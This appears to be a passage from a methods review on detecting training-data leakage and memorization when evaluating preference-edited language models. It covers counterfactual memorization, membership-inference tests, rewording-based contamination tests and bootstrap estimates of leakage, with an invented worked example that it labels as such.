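If an edited model does well on outcomes close to its training data and badly on distant ones, it may have memorized answers that leaked into the test, or its preferences may really have changed, but only for outcomes of a certain kind. The drop in score looks the same in both cases, but only leakage makes the score on close outcomes a misleading guide to how the model would do on other outcomes of that kind.

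Nie and colleagues found that the effects of value training can be narrow. Training against conformity lowered the models' ratings of held-out conformity descriptions by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but their verdicts on the Reddit posts moved slightly the wrong way. Many of the training descriptions were about following rules and showing restraint. After the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to emphasize action while preserving the value, all three models' verdicts moved in the intended direction. Rewriting descriptions of three other values in the opposite way weakened their effect.

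The training data contained no Reddit posts before or after the rewriting, so a change in leakage cannot explain these differences. The wording of the training items affected how far the new ratings carried over to another task. This also makes detecting paraphrase leakage harder, because two descriptions that a model judge labels equivalent may have different effects as training data.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need test items that are similar in kind to the training items but don't reword any of them. Suppose an edit trains a model on outcomes about possessions, including the kayak.

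| Test outcomes | If answers leaked | If the change is real but narrow | If the change is broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained possessions, reworded | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| New possessions, with no rewording in training | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Outcomes of another kind, such as changes in tax law | No gain | No gain | Gain |

Only the middle row distinguishes leaked answers from a narrow change. Most studies lack this row because they did not remove rewordings from their nearest test items or did not report doing so. Researchers would also need each group's score from before training. Accuracy is a safer measure than the distance between distributions, because rescaling a model's confidence does not change which of two answers the model assigns the higher probability.

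The experiment with planted outcomes proposed earlier would be a more direct test. If leaked answers explain an edit's gain, only the planted outcomes should improve over the unedited model. If the edit caused a narrow change of preference, the outcomes kept out of training should improve about as much as the planted ones.

In the Anthropic experiments, the evidence supports a narrow change more than leaked answers, because thousands of correct decisions in similar scenarios had so little effect on their own. But Kutasov and colleagues describe those scenarios only as similar in structure to the test, so some could have nearly restated it. For the survey studies, the question remains open until someone repeats the tests without reworded questions. The utility-control data cannot settle it, because the test has almost no new outcomes.

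## Tests for memorized pairs in the trained model

All the overlap searches described so far require the training data, which developers of leading models rarely release. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked the ten top models on a public leaderboard and found none with disclosed training data (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, 2024). Without the data, researchers can only test the trained model for signs that it has seen the evaluation pairs. Researchers who run a preference edit themselves can do better by training the model again without some of the pairs and comparing the results.

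### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization is a model's performance on a pair when that pair was in its training data, minus its performance when the pair was not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured it for reward models. For a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, they define it as

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb{E}\left[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid \text{pair in training}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid \text{pair not in training}\right]$$

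Each term is the average probability that the models give to the right ranking. A pair that gets 0.95 when it is in training and 0.70 when it is not has a memorization score of 0.25. Accuracy on that pair would be the same, because the model ranks the right response higher in both cases.

To estimate the two averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000). Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They made three passes through the data to study memorization, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one.

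The models memorized mostly easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues had expected a good reward model to learn general rules and memorize only difficult pairs. The models did better on training pairs when the human preference was stronger, but preference strength made little difference on pairs they had not seen. The researchers suggest that the models lowered their training loss by becoming more confident about pairs they already ranked correctly. For PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each preference, which may partly explain the result. Preference strength was not available for Community Alignment, where the pattern was similar.

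The models also memorized quirks of the datasets, such as which language model had written a response. They learned to prefer long responses that comply with the request and had to memorize exceptions, such as pairs where the user preferred a very short answer. These estimates are noisy because each pair was left out only five times, but a smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

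The same method would work for a preference edit if researchers left out every question about an outcome, in any wording. Leaving out single questions would show only what the exact combination added. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly left out all of a user's choices together. But several users in Community Alignment sometimes saw the same responses, so a few pairs that counted as unseen may have been in training with another user's label, which would make memorization look smaller than it was.

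### Tests on a single model

Training a model many times is expensive, and impossible for outsiders who have only the finished model. Membership inference tests estimate whether a particular item was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives to the item's text. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on such methods and tested three common assumptions, including that a model gives higher probability to texts it was trained on. On pretraining data, the tests did about as well as random guessing. A test can also appear to work when the texts used in training merely differ from the other texts in some other way, such as their date.

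Fine-tuning data are easier to detect, at least under some conditions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on fine-tuned models. Average AUROC was about 0.73 for several methods that use only the model and 0.89 for one that also uses a reference model, but it was near chance in other settings.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test for preference pairs. It compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before preference training:

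$$\Delta\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The first ratio is how much training raised the probability of the preferred response to prompt $x$, and the second is how much it raised that of the rejected response. A large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data. The table shows the test's AUROC (0.5 is chance) for Mistral-7B.

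| Training method | Stack Exchange answers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Unlike DPO, PPO uses the pairs only to train a separate reward model. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores, so individual pairs leave much less trace in it.

The test also failed on film reviews after DPO. The preferred review was always the more positive one, and the model learned this rule within a fifth of one pass through the data. It then treated trained and untrained pairs alike, so the test could not distinguish them. Feng and colleagues' result suggests how the test would perform on a preference edit. The utility-control experiment trained the model directly on answers, as DPO does, and the unedited model is available as a reference. But if the edited model learned one consistent value per outcome, it would answer trained and recombined pairs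 equally well, and the test could not distinguish those either.

### Confidence in original and reworded questions

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, look for contamination of a whole benchmark by comparing a model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on rewordings. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model rewords each question without changing the answer.
2. The tested model answers both versions.
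3. For each version, the researchers ask the tested model whether its own answer is correct, and record the probability it gives to "Yes" as its confidence.
4. They subtract the confidence on the rewording, $c_i'$, from the confidence on the original, $c_i$, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

With $n$ questions, an average difference of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, the test statistic is

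$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

They count a benchmark as contaminated if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time ($p<0.05$). To check the method, they fine-tuned two models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on the answers to 1,000 questions published after the models' release. On these questions, the p-values were 0.00000006 for Llama 2 and 0.0002 for Mistral. On 400 questions left out of training, the p-values were 0.92 and 0.75. The original models showed no significant difference on either set.

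The validation also tested a method that prompts the model to complete a question from its opening. It missed the contamination because the models had trained on the answers and not on the text of the questions, and it raised false alarms on the original models. The utility-control experiment also trained only on the answer letters, so asking the edited model to recite its training questions would probably reveal little.

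Zhang and colleagues then tested ten openly available models on six benchmarks. Of the 60 results, 24 were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. However, human reviewers judged only about 90% of the rewordings to be correct, and a model might be less confident about a badly worded question even if it had never seen the original. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so a small p-value does not mean contamination raised scores by much.

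### Why rewordings can hide contamination

This comparison only works if training raises confidence more on the original wording than on the rewording. Suppose that training on a question raises the model's confidence by $g$, and that a share $k$ of this gain carries over to other wordings. The average difference is then

$$g-kg=(1-k)g$$

If half the gain carries over, the difference is half as large, and the test needs four times as many questions to detect it equally reliably. If the model trained on a rewording instead of the original, the gain is about $kg$ on both versions, so the expected difference is zero no matter how much the training inflated the score.

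*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating $k$, although the data measure accuracy, not confidence. The researchers tested two mathematics models on questions from the models' known training data, on rewordings of those questions, and on new versions with different numbers and answers. They made the models answer immediately, because step-by-step reasoning can produce the right answer even if the model doesn't remember it.

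| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | New numbers | Share of gap that survives rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% | 70% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, divides the reworded questions' advantage over the new ones by the original questions' advantage over the new ones. Comparing only originals with rewordings would therefore miss between 57% and 70% of the apparent effect of memorization. At these values of $k$, the test would need roughly 5 to 11 times as many questions as it would if memorizing the originals gave no advantage on the rewordings.

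The versions with new numbers seem to be a fair comparison. On GSM1K, a benchmark published after both models' training, accuracy on the original questions and on these versions differed by only one or two points. Lan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on six rewordings of each question in half of a dataset. Their comparison with new numbers gave strong evidence of contamination for that half and little or none for the other. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) similarly reports that training models that answer questions about images on rewordings raised their scores on the original questions, and that a test that changed the content still detected the contamination.

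Forced-choice questions already require an immediate answer, so that part of Lan and colleagues' method needs no change. Their step of changing the numbers in mathematics problems is harder to adapt. Anyone can calculate the answer to a problem with new numbers, and the problem stays about as hard, but no rule turns "You receive a kayak." into a different outcome that the simulated citizens would find equally easy to rank. Comparing answers across wordings of the same outcome doesn't help much either, because a memorized answer can carry over to a new wording just as a changed preference can. For preference edits, the most useful comparison is with outcomes that did not appear in training in any wording.

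### Memorized questionnaires

Like preference tests, psychological questionnaires have no right answers, and many are available online. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires covering personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

| Task | Average result | Comparison | GPT-5 |
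|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an item from its number | Similarity of 0.31 to the real item | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait | 0.56 |
| Fill in an item's key word | 39% correct | No clean model available | 79% |
| Name the trait an item measures | F1 of 0.94 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits | 1.00 |
| Answer so as to get a given score | Off by 0.45 points | Off by 1.73 when guessing on a five-point scale | 0.10 |

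Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for two of the questionnaires. Their evidence is convincing for some models, such as GPT-5, but less so for the average model, whose recalled items were no closer to the real ones than a generic definition would be. The high scores on the last two tasks are weak evidence of memorization, because a model can infer from the wording that an item about being talkative measures extraversion. But those scores show that models can produce whatever profile a tester requests, even on items they have not memorized.

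A published list of outcomes could end up in training data in the same way. Testing the unedited model too accounts for this, because anything it memorized in earlier training also raises its starting score.

### The nearest-neighbour baseline

Researchers can calculate how well simple copying would do, rather than testing the model itself for memorization. The nearest-neighbour baseline gives each test question the answer to the most similar training question.

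Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared such a baseline with three language models on two surveys, one about automated vehicles (22 questions, 500 respondents) and one about light electric vehicles (21 questions, 426 respondents). They hid some of each person's answers, and the models had to predict them from the rest. The baseline combined the question and each possible answer into a sentence, then chose the sentence with the highest embedding similarity to any one of the person's earlier responses.

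On the automated-vehicle survey, all three language models agreed with the real answers better than the baseline did, whether they had 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers. On the other survey, two of the models beat the baseline at 50%, only one did at 80%, and none did at 20%. With few answers, the models may have relied on little more than similarity between questions. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also note that the automated-vehicle data are public and the other data are not, so memorization may have helped on the first survey. The surveys also cover different topics, so it is hard to tell whether memorization or topic explains the difference in results.

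For a preference edit, a good version of this baseline would give each test outcome the fitted utility of its most similar training outcome, then choose the outcome with the higher utility. Suppose a test question compares a canoe with an afternoon of filing receipts, and the most similar training outcomes are a kayak and sorting old photographs. The baseline would choose the canoe if the citizens ranked the kayak above sorting the photographs. Unlike the text-free score, it can make predictions about fully new pairs.

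If the edited model does no better than this baseline on fully new pairs, its success there may come entirely from training on similar outcomes. Beating the baseline is less informative, because opposites such as losing and receiving a kayak can have similar embeddings, and the baseline would then copy the wrong utility.

### Estimating leakage from the difference in gains

Researchers who control the training can estimate how much a test on familiar outcomes overstates an edit's effect on new ones. They first assign meaning clusters, each containing every wording of one outcome, at random to training or to the test. They then measure accuracy before and after the edit on pairs of seen outcomes and on fully new pairs. If $A$ is accuracy, the estimate is

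$$L=\left(A^{\text{after}}_{\text{seen}}-A^{\text{before}}_{\text{seen}}\right)-\left(A^{\text{after}}_{\text{new}}-A^{\text{before}}_{\text{new}}\right)$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test pairs | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen outcomes in new combinations | 73% | 91% | 18 points |
| The same pairs, reworded | 72% | 87% | 15 points |
| Fully new pairs | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

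The estimate is 10 points (18 − 8) for seen outcomes and 7 points for reworded ones. Comparing only the scores after training would give 13 points for seen outcomes, but 3 of those points come from a difference that existed before the edit. Random assignment keeps such differences small on average, so neither group has much more room to improve than the other.

The 10 points are an estimate of how much of the gain depends on having trained on those particular outcomes. They don't come from memorizing whole pairs, because the model never saw these combinations in training. To find out how much comes from remembering whole pairs, researchers can also measure the gain on repeated pairs and subtract the gain on recombined ones.

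Undetected rewordings make the estimate too low. If a fifth of the pairs counted as new were reworded training pairs, the measured gain on new pairs would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 15, or 9.4 points, and the estimate would fall from 10 to 8.6.

Researchers should report the gains on trained and untrained questions as well as the difference between them, because the same total gain can have different sources. When Lan and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewordings of half a dataset, accuracy rose on that half and stayed about level on the other, so nearly all the gain was specific to the trained questions. In the murder-mystery experiment of Spiesberger and colleagues, both halves improved by about 20 points, so the difference would be close to zero. The mysteries all came from one generator, while Lan and colleagues used more varied questions, which may explain why learning carried over to the untrained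 half only in the murder-mystery experiment.

### Why pairs are not independent observations

Reserving 75 outcomes gives 2,775 fully new pairs, but each outcome appears in 74 of them. If the edit wrongly moves one outcome from the middle of the ranking to the top, about 37 answers become wrong and accuracy falls by 1.3 points. The usual margin-of-error formula treats those 37 errors as independent.

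Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the change in a pair's result (1 if the answer became right, −1 if it became wrong and 0 if it stayed the same). Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the changes for two pairs that share an outcome. With $n$ outcomes and $N=n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each pair shares an outcome with $2(n-2)$ others. If pairs with no outcome in common are independent, the standard error of the gain is

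$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{1+2(n-2)\rho}$$

If the 8-point gain on new pairs in the invented example comes from 15% of answers becoming right and 7% becoming wrong, the standard deviation is 0.46.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 points | 6.3 to 9.7 | 2,775 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 3.0 to 13.0 | 334 |
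| 0.1 | 3.5 points | 1.2 to 14.8 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 points | −1.5 to 17.5 | 92 |

Even a modest correlation would make the leakage estimate much less precise than it appears. With a correlation of 0.1, and as many test pairs of seen outcomes as of new ones, the interval for the 10-point estimate would run from about 2 to 18 points, compared with 7.5 to 12.5 if all pairs were treated as independent. Asking more questions about the same 75 outcomes would not help much. Halving the error would take about four times as many outcomes.

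Researchers don't need to know the correlation, because they can estimate the uncertainty by resampling outcomes:

1. Draw 75 meaning clusters at random from the 75 reserved ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Weight each test pair by the number of times its first cluster was drawn multiplied by the number of times its second was drawn.
3. Do the same for the seen outcomes, drawing as many clusters as there are in training.
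4. Recalculate both gains and the difference between them, keeping the results before and after training together for each pair.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl followed the same principle when they resampled whole respondents instead of single answers, because one person's answers are related.

Resampling does not capture variation between training runs, but the five runs proposed earlier, each with a different fifth of the outcomes reserved, would. Each outcome would be in the training data for four runs and left out of one, the same proportions that Verhoeven and colleagues used, so the runs would also give a rough measure of counterfactual memorization for each outcome.
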